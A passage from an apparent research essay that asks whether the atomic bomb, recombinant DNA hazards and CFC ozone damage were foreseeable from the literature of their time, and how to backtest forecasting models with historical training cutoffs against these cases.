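The answer depends on which of three judgments is meant. Scientists and novelists imagined energy from atoms within a few years of the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. Physicists identified a mechanism in early 1939, when they found that uranium nuclei split and that this might cause a chain reaction, in which each splitting sets off more. The judgment that somebody could build a bomb and deliver it during the war came in 1940, in a secret memorandum. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects four decades of public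 and private remarks on atomic energy, so readers can go through the record date by date.

### Before 1932: energy without a method

The heat from radium was a good reason to take atomic energy seriously. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a radium sample stayed slightly warmer than its surroundings. The physicist Ernest Rutherford argued in a 1904 textbook that uranium and thorium must hold a similar store of energy and release it more slowly. His former collaborator, the chemist Frederick Soddy, later wrote that radioactive elements gave off nearly a million times as much energy as anyone had obtained from the same weight of matter. No other branch of chemistry had a measured energy source on that scale. A hazard counts as foreseeable when the literature gives reason to rank it well above comparable research, so radioactivity was arguably already a foreseeable source of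 danger.

The argument against foreseeability is that nobody could control the energy released by radioactive decay. In April 1914 Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences that all attempts to change the rate of decay had failed. He mentioned a recent novel by H. G. Wells in which people learn to control the energy and make atomic bombs, and said this did not look promising at present.

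Wells (1914) credited long passages of *The World Set Free* to a chapter of Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium*, as did a May 1914 Scientific American review, reprinted as *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*. Wells could therefore get the idea of an atomic weapon from published science, but he got the mechanism wrong. Strub, in *Soddy, Wells und die Atombombe*, notes that Wells's chemist, Holsten, makes bismuth decay artificially. The novel's bombs are no more violent than ordinary explosives but keep burning, with a half-life of seventeen days.

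Published guesses about when atomic energy would arrive varied widely. Wells set his atomic war in 1956, and in a preface from 1921 he allowed that atomic energy might not arrive until 2056. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that it might come soon or in a century, but would certainly come. In 1924 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane put it after travel to the moon. A forecaster who averaged these opinions would reasonably have given a bomb by 1945 a low probability.

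The American physicist Robert Millikan denied that there was any danger. He wrote in 1930 that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork" and that people could do no titanic damage. Francis Aston's measurements of atomic weights partly supported him. They implied that only the heaviest elements, which make up less than one percent of all matter, would release energy by breaking apart. But the measurements also showed which elements could be dangerous, and Badash and colleagues point out that one percent of the minable crust is still a very large amount.

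Many of the early warnings were much too strong. In 1903 Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that a suitable detonator might return to chaos. Aston mentioned in 1922 that all the water on earth might detonate at once, though he thought this too remote to take seriously, and during the Second World War physicists had to consider whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. A model that repeated Soddy's warning would seem to have foreseen the bomb but would have greatly overstated the harm, so a backtest should also record how much harm the model expects.

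Talkie's 1930 cutoff falls in this period, before James Chadwick identified the neutron, the particle that made the bomb possible, in 1932. A low answer from talkie would therefore not be a failure. A high answer would need checking for leakage, but the words "atomic bomb" would not be evidence of leakage, since Wells used them in 1914.

### 1932 and 1933: the neutron, moonshine and a secret idea

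Physicists studied nuclei by firing particles at them. The nucleus repels protons because both are positively charged, but neutrons have no charge and enter it far more easily. In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory, split lithium nuclei with protons from an accelerator, and newspapers promised that the discovery would end manual labour.

Each split nucleus released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy used for single atoms), but only one proton in 100 million hit its target. Even at 20,000 electron volts per proton, which was low for an accelerator, accelerating 100 million protons would take more than 100,000 times the energy released by the one hit.

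Rutherford discussed such experiments at the British Association's meeting in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (A. F., 1933), *Nature*'s report of the session, gives the date as 11 September. Accounts of his most famous remark differ. Badash and colleagues quote him as saying that anyone who claims we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" is talking moonshine. The London *Times* version, reproduced in the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (Backreaction, 2011), applies the word to anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms. A cable in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), went further and reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

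Rutherford's qualified statement was true of 1933, but omitting the qualification makes it look like a forecast that failed within twelve years. A model trained mostly on newspapers, like GPT-1964, might learn only the unqualified versions.

The remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that year and settled in London. He soon realized that if an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would supply its own projectiles, avoiding the problem of poor aim. Starting from a single neutron, 67 doublings would produce more than a hundred billion billion neutrons without further use of an accelerator.

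Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium and later indium, and was wrong about both. He began filing patents in the spring of 1934 and assigned the one on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it from being published. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he had anticipated the reaction's use in explosives by then.

### 1934 to 1938: a suggestion that few people noticed

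In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and obtained several unfamiliar radioactive products. The group had split the nucleus without realising it, and most physicists believed it had made elements heavier than uranium. That year the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Badash and colleagues overlook her when they write that nobody seems to have speculated about this. Ord (2022) writes in a footnote to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that she offered no proof and that her paper was not influential.

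By the end of 1935, several of the necessary ideas were in print. Aston's measurements implied that heavy nuclei would release energy if they broke up, Noddack had suggested that they could break up, and neutrons could reach them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted in his 1935 Nobel lecture that researchers would learn to produce explosive transformations, "veritable chemical chain reactions". Software for literature-based discovery is meant to connect published ideas like these, and a strong model might have done so.

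It is doubtful that they made a bomb probable, though. A chain reaction needs spare neutrons, and nobody had evidence that a broken nucleus would release them. In about four decades of experiments, physicists had seen nuclei give off nothing larger than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons). Noddack's paper also stands out today because she was right. To judge how much weight it deserved in 1934, testers would have to know how many other unproven suggestions about the nucleus from around that time were never confirmed. The paper was in German, so the training data of an English-only model might not include it.

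Experts were mostly pessimistic. Niels Bohr said in January 1936 that practical nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Rutherford was more hopeful in a public lecture that month. He said the neutron would open up new possibilities if somebody could find a way to produce slow neutrons in quantity using little energy, which fission later roughly provided.

Even Szilard gave up on a chain reaction for a while. In the last days of 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he had ruled out a chain reaction in indium. In Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had just found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons.

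### January to April 1939: the mechanism

Barium is much lighter than uranium, so its presence meant that the uranium nucleus had split into large pieces. In their January 1939 paper, Hahn and Strassmann still allowed that a series of coincidences might have misled them. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch had worked out an explanation over Christmas. They calculated that each split released about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts in the most energetic chemical reactions.

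When Frisch told Bohr about fission, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" He thought physicists should have seen it earlier. That may have been hindsight bias, so his reaction is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted fission.

Once physicists knew about fission, the idea of a chain reaction came easily. Ord counts only two people who had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before fission was discovered, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, and neither had published it. After the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently, all within about a week. Frisch did not think of it himself, and when a colleague suggested it, he reasoned that uranium deposits could not exist if fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

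The earliest printed link between fission and explosives that Badash and colleagues found is in the 11 February 1939 issue of *Science News Letter*. The magazine told readers to discount predictions that fission experiments might blow up the world.

Physicists still had to find out whether uranium released neutrons when it split. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published papers on this in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April. In the second, they estimated that each fission released 3.5 neutrons. The correct value is about 2.5, but either number would be enough to sustain a chain reaction if few enough neutrons escaped or were absorbed without causing another fission.

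Scientists in several countries told their governments almost at once. On 24 April two German chemists wrote to their War Office about a possible explosive, and on 29 April an official conference decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany. On 26 April a British minister asked colleagues to secure Belgium's uranium. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant a bomb could be built that would destroy a city.

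People in rival countries read the same paper, mostly without access to Szilard's secrets, and came to similar conclusions, which is close to a natural version of the backtest. But they were experts who expected a war, so they were more inclined than most readers to look for a weapon.

### Summer 1939 to 1940: could anyone build one?

In June 1939 the Berlin physicist Siegfried Flügge published a review of the practical uses of nuclear energy. He concluded that uranium could release this energy in an exceedingly violent explosion. Newspapers had been writing about the possible destruction of New York since the spring. Badash and colleagues say that any literate person in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable.

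Most experts still doubted that anyone could make a bomb soon. Bohr had proposed that slow neutrons split only a rare form of uranium, and separating enough of it looked hopeless. At Princeton on 16 April, he told colleagues that a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. Szilard wrote in late March that a bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it. The British physicists George Thomson and Lawrence Bragg thought uranium had an even chance of working as a power source and was far less likely to work as an explosive. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, didn't believe a bomb was possible.

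Bohr was right that building a fission weapon would take an enormous industrial effort, but he exaggerated the burden. Ord puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion and its peak workforce at about 125,000 people, yet spending peaked at only 0.4 percent of national output. Little in the physics journals would have helped a forecaster guess whether a government would pay for this.

In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb needed far less of the rare isotope uranium-235 than physicists had assumed. This made it seem possible to build one during the war. They sent the result to the British government in a secret memorandum and did not publish it, so a model limited to the public literature would not have it, whatever wartime cutoff was used.

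| Cutoff | Energy from atoms | Mechanism | Deliverable weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Widely discussed | None; no neutron yet | In fiction |
| End of 1933 | Measured in single reactions, at a large net loss | Neutron in print; Szilard's chain reaction secret | In fiction |
| End of 1935 | Still at a net loss | Noddack's suggestion in print but not influential | No serious published estimate |
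| February 1939 | Large release from each uranium nucleus | Fission in print; spare neutrons uncertain | First mentions in the press |
| Summer 1939 | As in February | Fission and spare neutrons both in print | Widely discussed; most experts doubtful |
| End of 1940 | As in February | As in summer 1939 | Judged feasible, but only in secret |

This timeline could help testers detect leakage. An estimate made without hindsight should stay low until the end of 1938, rise steeply between January and April 1939, and then change much less, because the next big advance was secret. Knowledge of Hiroshima would more likely raise the estimate at every date, or make it climb steadily towards 1945. If a model's estimate is already high for 1935, the model is either using later knowledge or judging the evidence better than Bohr did.

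### What would a model miss by reading only published text?

The largest omission from a backtest that uses only published text would be Szilard's idea of a neutron chain reaction, which he kept secret. Such a backtest would date the idea about five years later than a well-connected person could have heard of it. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a study by Katja Grace that examined whether Szilard really had predicted nuclear weapons years in advance. MIRI lists among his successful predictions that a chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, but warns that nobody had independently vetted the study's conclusions.

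Rutherford's private remarks also complicate his record, but they don't all suggest that he foresaw more than he said in public. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether he meant it seriously. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, claims that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy in public to delay a terrible weapon. If so, a model that took the moonshine remark at face value would be misled about what he believed. But Rutherford had also told an old friend that he slept soundly, because if atoms could disintegrate in that way it should have happened long ago.

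From 1939 onwards, some physicists also tried to keep results out of print. Around 1 February Szilard asked Fermi to keep quiet about chain reactions, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" By March Fermi had agreed to delay some papers, but the Paris team refused and the effort collapsed. American physicists did not withhold results effectively until mid-1940. According to Ord, the work they withheld included the idea of a second type of bomb. Fission could therefore look less important in the journals of 1941 than in those of 1939, although governments were taking it more seriously.

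In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists had disappeared from the journals, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. A model could do the same only if its corpus were nearly complete. Otherwise, it could not distinguish a physicist who had stopped publishing from one whose later papers had not been scanned.

### Two ways to ask the question

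Suppose a tester sets the cutoff at June 1938. This question gives the answer away:

> What is the probability that firing neutrons at uranium will lead to a weapon that destroys a city by August 1945?

It names the element, the particle and the kind of harm, and its deadline is suspiciously exact.

A better question makes the model find the danger itself:

> Here are all the subject headings from the 1937 index of a physics and chemistry abstracting journal. For each heading, give the probability that research under it will lead, by June 1958, to a device or substance that kills at least 10,000 people in a single event. For any probability above 1 percent, explain how the harm would happen and what would have to be discovered first.

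The editors chose the headings in 1937, so the list does not reflect what later turned out to matter. Every heading has the same deadline, and a poison gas could meet the threshold as easily as a bomb. The question also tests foreseeability directly, because it shows whether the model ranks nuclear research well above comparable fields. The explanation would show whether that ranking is based on a mechanism or only on a general fear like Soddy's. A tester who knows about Hiroshima still chose the threshold and the deadline, so it would be sensible to try several of each.

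For June 1938, a good answer would give nuclear transformations a few percent and most other headings much less. The tester could then repeat the question with cutoffs in February and June 1939 to see whether the estimate for nuclear transformations rises when it should.

### What credit would Wells, Szilard and Rutherford earn?

Wells would get credit for recognising that atomic energy could become a weapon and for publishing the idea 31 years before Hiroshima, but none for the mechanism and little for the timing. Holsten makes his discovery in 1933, only a year before the real discovery of artificial radioactivity, but that was probably luck. Wells himself said the misses in the story far outnumbered the hits. The novel also gives no probabilities, so a tester cannot tell whether he thought atomic bombs were likely or just good material. To score him as a forecaster, the tester would have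 to count the predictions in his other books too.

Szilard would get the most credit. By 1934 he had thought of the chain reaction and its explosive use, when almost nobody else had thought of either. But he chose the wrong elements, was close to abandoning the idea in December 1938, and doubted in 1939 that an aeroplane could carry the bomb. He would get no credit for his early work in a test confined to published text, because that work left no published text to score. It is still a useful benchmark, since it shows what one person could work out from the physics of 1933.

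Rutherford was right that the methods of 1933 could not produce useful energy. On whether anyone would find a better method by 1945, the *Times* version of his remark would score badly, while the version with the qualification does not address that question. He deserves more credit for his 1936 lecture, in which he identified the discovery that would change the outlook. That would have been more useful to a review board than Wells's novel, because the board would have known what to watch for when the news from Berlin arrived.

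## Were the hazards of recombinant DNA foreseeable, and did they exist?

By 1974, biologists had good reason to rank recombinant DNA above most other research as a possible danger, but the epidemics they feared did not happen. Leading scientists published their warning within a year of the first working experiments and voluntarily stopped some of the work, whereas the most important warnings about fission were secret and most experts doubted that anyone could build a bomb soon. Recombinant DNA is a useful control case because a forecaster that merely repeats expert alarm would do badly on it. However, the case is hard to score because the precautions may have prevented the harm.

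### Pollack's objection

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He then wanted to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg on 28 June to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the most detailed chronology of the affair.

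Pollack had taught Mertz at the workshop. In an interview for the DNA Learning Center's *Outrage over recombinant DNA, Paul Berg*, Berg recalled that Pollack was alarmed at the idea of putting genes known to cause cancer in animals into a bacterium from the human intestine. The worst outcome anyone feared was a cancer epidemic. Pollack's evidence was that SV40 made human cells in culture look like tumour cells, but nobody had shown that it caused cancer in people.

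Time's *Doomsday* reports that Berg knew countless laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and that the virus had contaminated early polio vaccine without doing any apparent harm. He nevertheless consulted other scientists and postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. He later told Discover that he could not know whether the experiment was "100 percent safe". An experiment with a one in a million chance of harm would fail that standard. So Berg's decision to wait is poor evidence that he thought harm was likely, and a tester shouldn't convert it into a high probability.

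In January 1973, Berg brought about 100 scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. Fredrickson writes that they found no evidence that any of the known viruses caused human cancer. Data on several million people who had received contaminated polio vaccine showed no change in the rate or type of cancer, though a fuller study was clearly needed. Andrew Lewis, a virologist who had worried about sharing his own hybrid viruses, said the participants felt less concerned afterwards.

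### From the first molecules to a moratorium

Berg's group made its hybrid molecule in 1972 but did not put it into bacteria. Cohen explains in *The Manipulation of Genes* that the group cut open the closed loops of SV40 and bacterial-virus DNA with an enzyme called EcoRI, then treated the ends with further enzymes so that they would join. Nobody yet knew that EcoRI left sticky ends by itself. Once Mertz discovered this, joining DNA became much easier, and many more laboratories could do it.

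Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer then used EcoRI to join two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) that carried resistance to different antibiotics. The combined plasmid worked when they put it into *E. coli*. Boyer described the method in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, and someone in the audience remarked that "now we can combine any DNA". Two researchers from Cambridge, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the chairs to schedule a discussion of the dangers. The next morning the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee.

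The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the request. Their draft (Singer and Soll, 1973) stated that some of the hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public, and did not mention benefits. In September, *Science* printed a milder version, which is the only one a model trained on the journals would learn. It said that some of the molecules might prove hazardous, and added that the experiments could advance knowledge and help with human health problems.

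The alarm also reached the general press. In October The Spectator (1973), a British weekly, reported a warning from Ziff, who stressed that the risks were hypothetical and that the body has defences against foreign DNA, though nobody had tested whether those defences would be enough. So by the end of 1973 a model would have had public warnings and some of the reasons for doubting them, but very little data on the bacteria.

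The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. The resulting Berg letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in July and asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. Type 2 would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA that could copy itself. The letter also asked scientists to weigh carefully any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria.

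The eleven signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They gave no probabilities, and phrases such as "might possibly" could mean anything from one in a million to one in three. The table lists the main fears and the evidence available by the second Asilomar conference in February 1975.

| Feared outcome | Who raised it | Evidence for concern | Evidence or argument against |
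|---|---|---|---|
| Gut bacteria with tumour-virus genes cause cancer | Pollack; the Berg letter | SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and transforms human cells in culture | No change in cancer among people who received contaminated polio vaccine |
| Drug-resistant or toxin-making bacteria spread | The Berg letter | Researchers had already joined two resistance genes, and *E. coli* can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease | The laboratory strain seemed unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria |
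| Animal DNA carries a hidden virus or makes a toxic product in bacteria | The Berg letter; an Asilomar working group | Many animal cells contain sequences in common with tumour viruses | Bacteria might copy animal genes without making proteins from them |

### Asilomar and the guidelines

Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 people met at Asilomar to decide what should replace it, and they agreed that most work could resume with safeguards.

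*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air, and matched each kind of experiment to a level. It also called for biological containment, using bacteria and plasmids that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. It recommended that some experiments not go ahead for the time being: cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make harmful products.

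Berg and colleagues acknowledged that early estimates of the risk were "difficult and intuitive" and that many hazards might prove less serious or less probable than they then suspected. A model's estimate based on the same information should have been just as open to revision.

Some of the sceptics at Asilomar knew more about epidemics than the people who drafted the rules. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal disease. He and William Smith presented experiments suggesting that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. When the panel on plasmids recommended extensive precautions, Anderson asked which of its members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had probably had too little.

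Other objections were about the rules as much as the risk. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without the panel's restrictions. At the final vote, four or five people opposed the provisional statement, including Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg. But Cohen protested that he hadn't seen the final wording, and Lederberg had worried that the recommendations would turn into legislation, so a tester could not safely count these votes as forecasts of no harm. Lewis, by contrast, wrote a one-man minority report asking for stricter conditions on work with animal viruses.

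The plasmid panel had considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for participants to take in those calculations. A model with time to read the whole report might therefore have judged the risk better than the participants did.

The day after the conference, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. The committee spent over a year turning its principles into detailed guidelines, which NIH published in 1976. Scientists who took NIH money had to follow them, and companies mostly did too. NIH substantially relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and revised them roughly every three months after that. In September 1979 the committee voted for a broad exemption for experiments with K-12.

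### What did the later tests find?

NIH sponsored a meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 to assess the risk from K-12. Specialists, including experts on infectious disease, reviewed whether the strain could settle in the gut, whether it could pass its new DNA to other bacteria, and whether added DNA could make it cause epidemics. They largely agreed that K-12 could not colonize a normal intestine and that a small piece of foreign DNA would not make it infectious.

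This changed many minds. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, had answered the Berg letter with a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. According to the National Library of Medicine, he came to see experiments with K-12 as harmless and called for easing the rules. By 1977 at least one signer of the Berg letter was also opposing legislation, arguing that the evidence no longer supported the original worry.

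Experiments published in 1979 tested the fear about tumour viruses more directly. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH chose polyoma virus because it infects mice very easily, so even a weak effect should be detectable. They inserted its DNA into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not cause polyoma infection. Some mice did become infected when the researchers injected them with purified DNA or bacterial viruses that carried two copies joined end to end, but this material was far less infectious than polyoma virus itself.

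People disagreed about what this meant. Putting the virus's DNA into bacteria looked very safe compared with handling the virus itself, but it created a route to infection that ordinary K-12 did not have. In December 1979 one member of the NIH committee wrote to the agency's director that the results suggested danger rather than safety. He also pointed out that supposedly disabled strains had survived in people better than predicted, and that nobody had tested whether they passed genes to the anaerobes, which make up most of the bacteria in the gut.

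His points about survival and gene transfer show that the tests had not covered every route, but they don't show that any route led to an epidemic. To start an epidemic, an organism has to escape, survive, spread and cause disease, and K-12 seemed poor at several of these.

### Credit, false alarm or no score?

No existing vintage model has a cutoff at the end of 1973, but suppose one did and gave recombinant DNA a 20 percent chance of causing a deadly epidemic by 1985. No such epidemic occurred. A tester could count the answer as foresight, count it as a false alarm, or leave it unscored because scientists took precautions.

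A forecast that recombinant DNA was hazardous arguably deserves credit even if the harm never occurred, because forecasts should be judged on the evidence available at the time. There was a plausible route to harm, and many of the field's leading scientists took it seriously enough to stop work. Grace's study for MIRI, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. Grace knew of no strong argument for safety that the earlier scientists ought to have seen, and tentatively supposed that they were right to act.

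But a 1 percent risk can be worth acting on, so Grace's conclusion does not justify a forecast of 20 percent. The best evidence for setting the forecast would be what specialists in gut bacteria had published about K-12 by 1973. If they had already shown that it survives poorly in people and rarely passes on its genes, a careful model should have given a lower figure. Written risk estimates from the time would also help. The polio vaccine data are already evidence against assigning a high probability to the feared tumour-virus hazard in particular.

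The argument that this was a false alarm is simpler. The model gave the epidemic a one in five chance, and it didn't happen. Grace points out that people who considered the risk smaller made better predictions than those who advised caution, even if the cautious people thought harm unlikely. Measured by Brier score, where lower is better, the smaller estimate did only slightly better. A forecast of 20 percent scores 0.04 and one of 2 percent scores 0.0004, while an alarmist forecast of 70 percent would score 0.49. One case is therefore very little evidence for choosing between 2 and 20 percent.

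The lack of harm in the early years is also weaker evidence than it seems. Within about four years of the Berg letter, scientists had carried out more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA and seen no sign of harm. If each had carried an independent 1 percent risk of visible harm, the chance of seeing none in 250 would have been only 8 percent. But if the risk was one in 10,000, the chance of seeing none would have been 98 percent. After 50,000 such experiments, that chance would fall below 1 percent, so the decades of routine use are much stronger evidence than the first few years.

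#### When precautions change the outcome

A tester might leave the forecast unscored because the people who heard the warning acted on it. Let h be the chance of harm without precautions and c the share of that risk the precautions remove. The chance of harm is then

h × (1 − c)

If h, the chance of harm without precautions, was 20 percent and the precautions removed 90 percent of the risk, the chance of harm was 2 percent. An uneventful decade would then be almost certain whether the model's estimate of h was right or far too high, so it would be little evidence either way. The same problem arises whenever people heed a warning, so it is worst for the most persuasive forecasters.

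However, c was not necessarily high. Grace doubts that the safeguards would have prevented an extreme disaster. If organisms escape about once a month and the precautions halve that rate, they halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache. But if the organism could destroy civilization, they delay the disaster by about a month. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed.

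That failure is evidence that K-12 experiments were safe. If containment had been perfect, the lack of an epidemic would show only that nothing got out. The more often modified bacteria escaped without harm, the less the safeguards can explain the good outcome. Grace suggests investigating how often harmless organisms escaped in the years after Asilomar, which would help to estimate c.

Another test is whether harm became more common after NIH relaxed the guidelines, as it should have if the precautions had been containing a serious danger. Grace reports wide agreement that recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe, and by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on it. The test is imperfect because NIH relaxed the rules for the experiments it had come to consider safest, and laboratory practice had improved in the meantime.

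For ordinary work with K-12, the evidence favours scoring a high forecast as a false alarm, because the later tests and the uneventful years after 1978 both suggest that h was small, whatever the value of c. For the experiments that Asilomar put off, there may be no outcome to score against. If nobody cloned a dangerous toxin gene without strict containment, a conditional warning about such work should stay unscored.

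A tester could avoid some of this trouble by asking two questions from the start:

> If laboratories handle recombinant bacteria as they handle other *E. coli* today, what is the probability that by 1985 one of these bacteria causes an outbreak that kills at least 1,000 people?

> What is the probability of such an outbreak if laboratories adopt the strictest containment now in use for dangerous microbes?

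The difference between the answers would show how much the model expected precautions to help. Only one of these situations can occur in any period, and the real one may fall between them, so the tester would still have to judge the other partly from experiments and escapes.

Repeating the questions at later cutoffs would also be informative. A model reasoning from the evidence of the day should give a higher probability of hazard in 1973 and 1974, when the technique became easy, and a lower one after the Falmouth meeting. A model that knows the outcome might give a low probability throughout, and its excellent Brier score would then reflect that knowledge rather than good reasoning from the evidence.

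### Which danger, and by when?

The scientists at Asilomar mostly feared that someone doing ordinary research would accidentally make a dangerous organism and that it would escape. Later concerns about engineered pathogens are largely about people who deliberately make a microbe more dangerous, to study it or to use it as a weapon. K-12's weakness is little reassurance there, because someone who wanted a dangerous microbe would start with a different one.

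People in the 1970s considered deliberate misuse. The organizers of Asilomar excluded biological warfare from the agenda, but Grace notes that one working group warned of military applications and recommended a treaty to ban them. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because the experiments that were already possible gave them enough to deal with. The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 included biological weapons on its programme.

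Later research has confirmed part of the broader worry. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that adding a single mouse gene to mousepox virus made it lethal to naturally resistant mice and to some vaccinated ones. They had been trying to make mice infertile to control pests. The experiment showed that recombinant DNA can make a virus more dangerous, even by accident, but it was done in mice almost thirty years after the Gordon Conference and caused no epidemic.

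Suppose the model of 1973 had written, "Recombinant DNA could produce a deadly new pathogen." If the tester reads this as a claim about K-12 and the following ten years, the model was wrong. If it means that the technique can make some virus deadlier in some animal, the mousepox experiment proved it right. If it means that an engineered pathogen will eventually kill many people, nobody can score it yet. A warning without a date can be confirmed but never refuted, so a forecaster who never gives dates will never have a false alarm on record.

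A sensible probability also depends on the deadline. A constant risk of 0.2 percent a year adds up to about 2 percent over ten years and 18 percent over a hundred. A model's answers could consistently include both figures, but a tester who recorded only the larger one might wrongly conclude that the model had overestimated the danger of the 1973 experiments.

Baltimore also told Grace in 2015 that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones, but that may not stay true. In 2024, scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody at Asilomar had on the agenda. If someone eventually built one and it caused a catastrophe, a tester should not count that in favour of the 1973 critics' warning about tumour genes in gut bacteria, because that warning would have given a review board no reason to look for mirror-image molecules.

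## Was ozone damage from CFCs foreseeable?

By 1971, chemists had published nearly everything needed to suspect that CFCs would destroy ozone. Nobody made the connection until late 1973, more than forty years after CFCs went on sale. In the recombinant DNA case, by contrast, scientists raised an alarm about a harm that never came. The CFC case is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a model trained on research from many fields could spot hazards that specialists miss. But the worst damage, the ozone hole over Antarctica, involved reactions that no forecast had included.

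### A gas chosen for its safety

Around 1930, manufacturers introduced CFCs to replace refrigerants that could burn, corrode metal or kill people. Freon, a brand of CFC, had 15 percent of the refrigerant market by 1938, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. CFCs were also ideal for spray cans, and by 1968 annual sales of CFC-powered cans had reached 2.3 billion. The gases were attractive because they reacted with almost nothing, which also meant that nothing near the ground would break them down once they escaped.

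The British scientist James Lovelock was the first to find out how much CFC had accumulated in the atmosphere. He had invented an extremely sensitive detector for such gases and wanted to know whether the summer haze in rural England was industrial smog. CFCs come only from industry, so he could use them as a marker. He found them in the air of western Ireland and then, in 1971 and 1972, on a voyage to Antarctica aboard the research ship *Shackleton*. His original readings, in the Science Museum Group's *James Lovelock’s notebook from the RRS Shackleton voyage*, show CFCs in both hemispheres. The amount of CFC-11 in the air roughly equaled all that manufacturers had ever made.

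Lovelock published the results in *Nature* in 1973, writing that "the presence of these compounds constitutes no conceivable hazard". According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ5. A Mystery Solved*, he later found this statement to be completely wrong. A model with a cutoff in mid-1973 would therefore have read an explicit assurance of safety from the person who knew most about CFCs in the air. *The Discovery of Global Warming*, a history of climate research, explains that he did not want to stir up environmentalists. If so, the statement is weak evidence that he had considered the upper atmosphere and found no danger there, but a model could not tell this from the journals alone.

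### How one chlorine atom destroys so much ozone

In 1930 the physicist Sidney Chapman explained how sunlight maintains the ozone layer. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen molecules, which have two atoms, into single atoms. Each single atom can join an intact oxygen molecule to make ozone, which has three atoms. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would harm living things at the surface. It disappears when it reacts with a single oxygen atom and both turn back into ordinary oxygen.

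CFCs drift upwards for decades. At about 25 to 30 kilometres they rise above most of the ozone and oxygen that had shielded them, and ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom (Cl). Two reactions then follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

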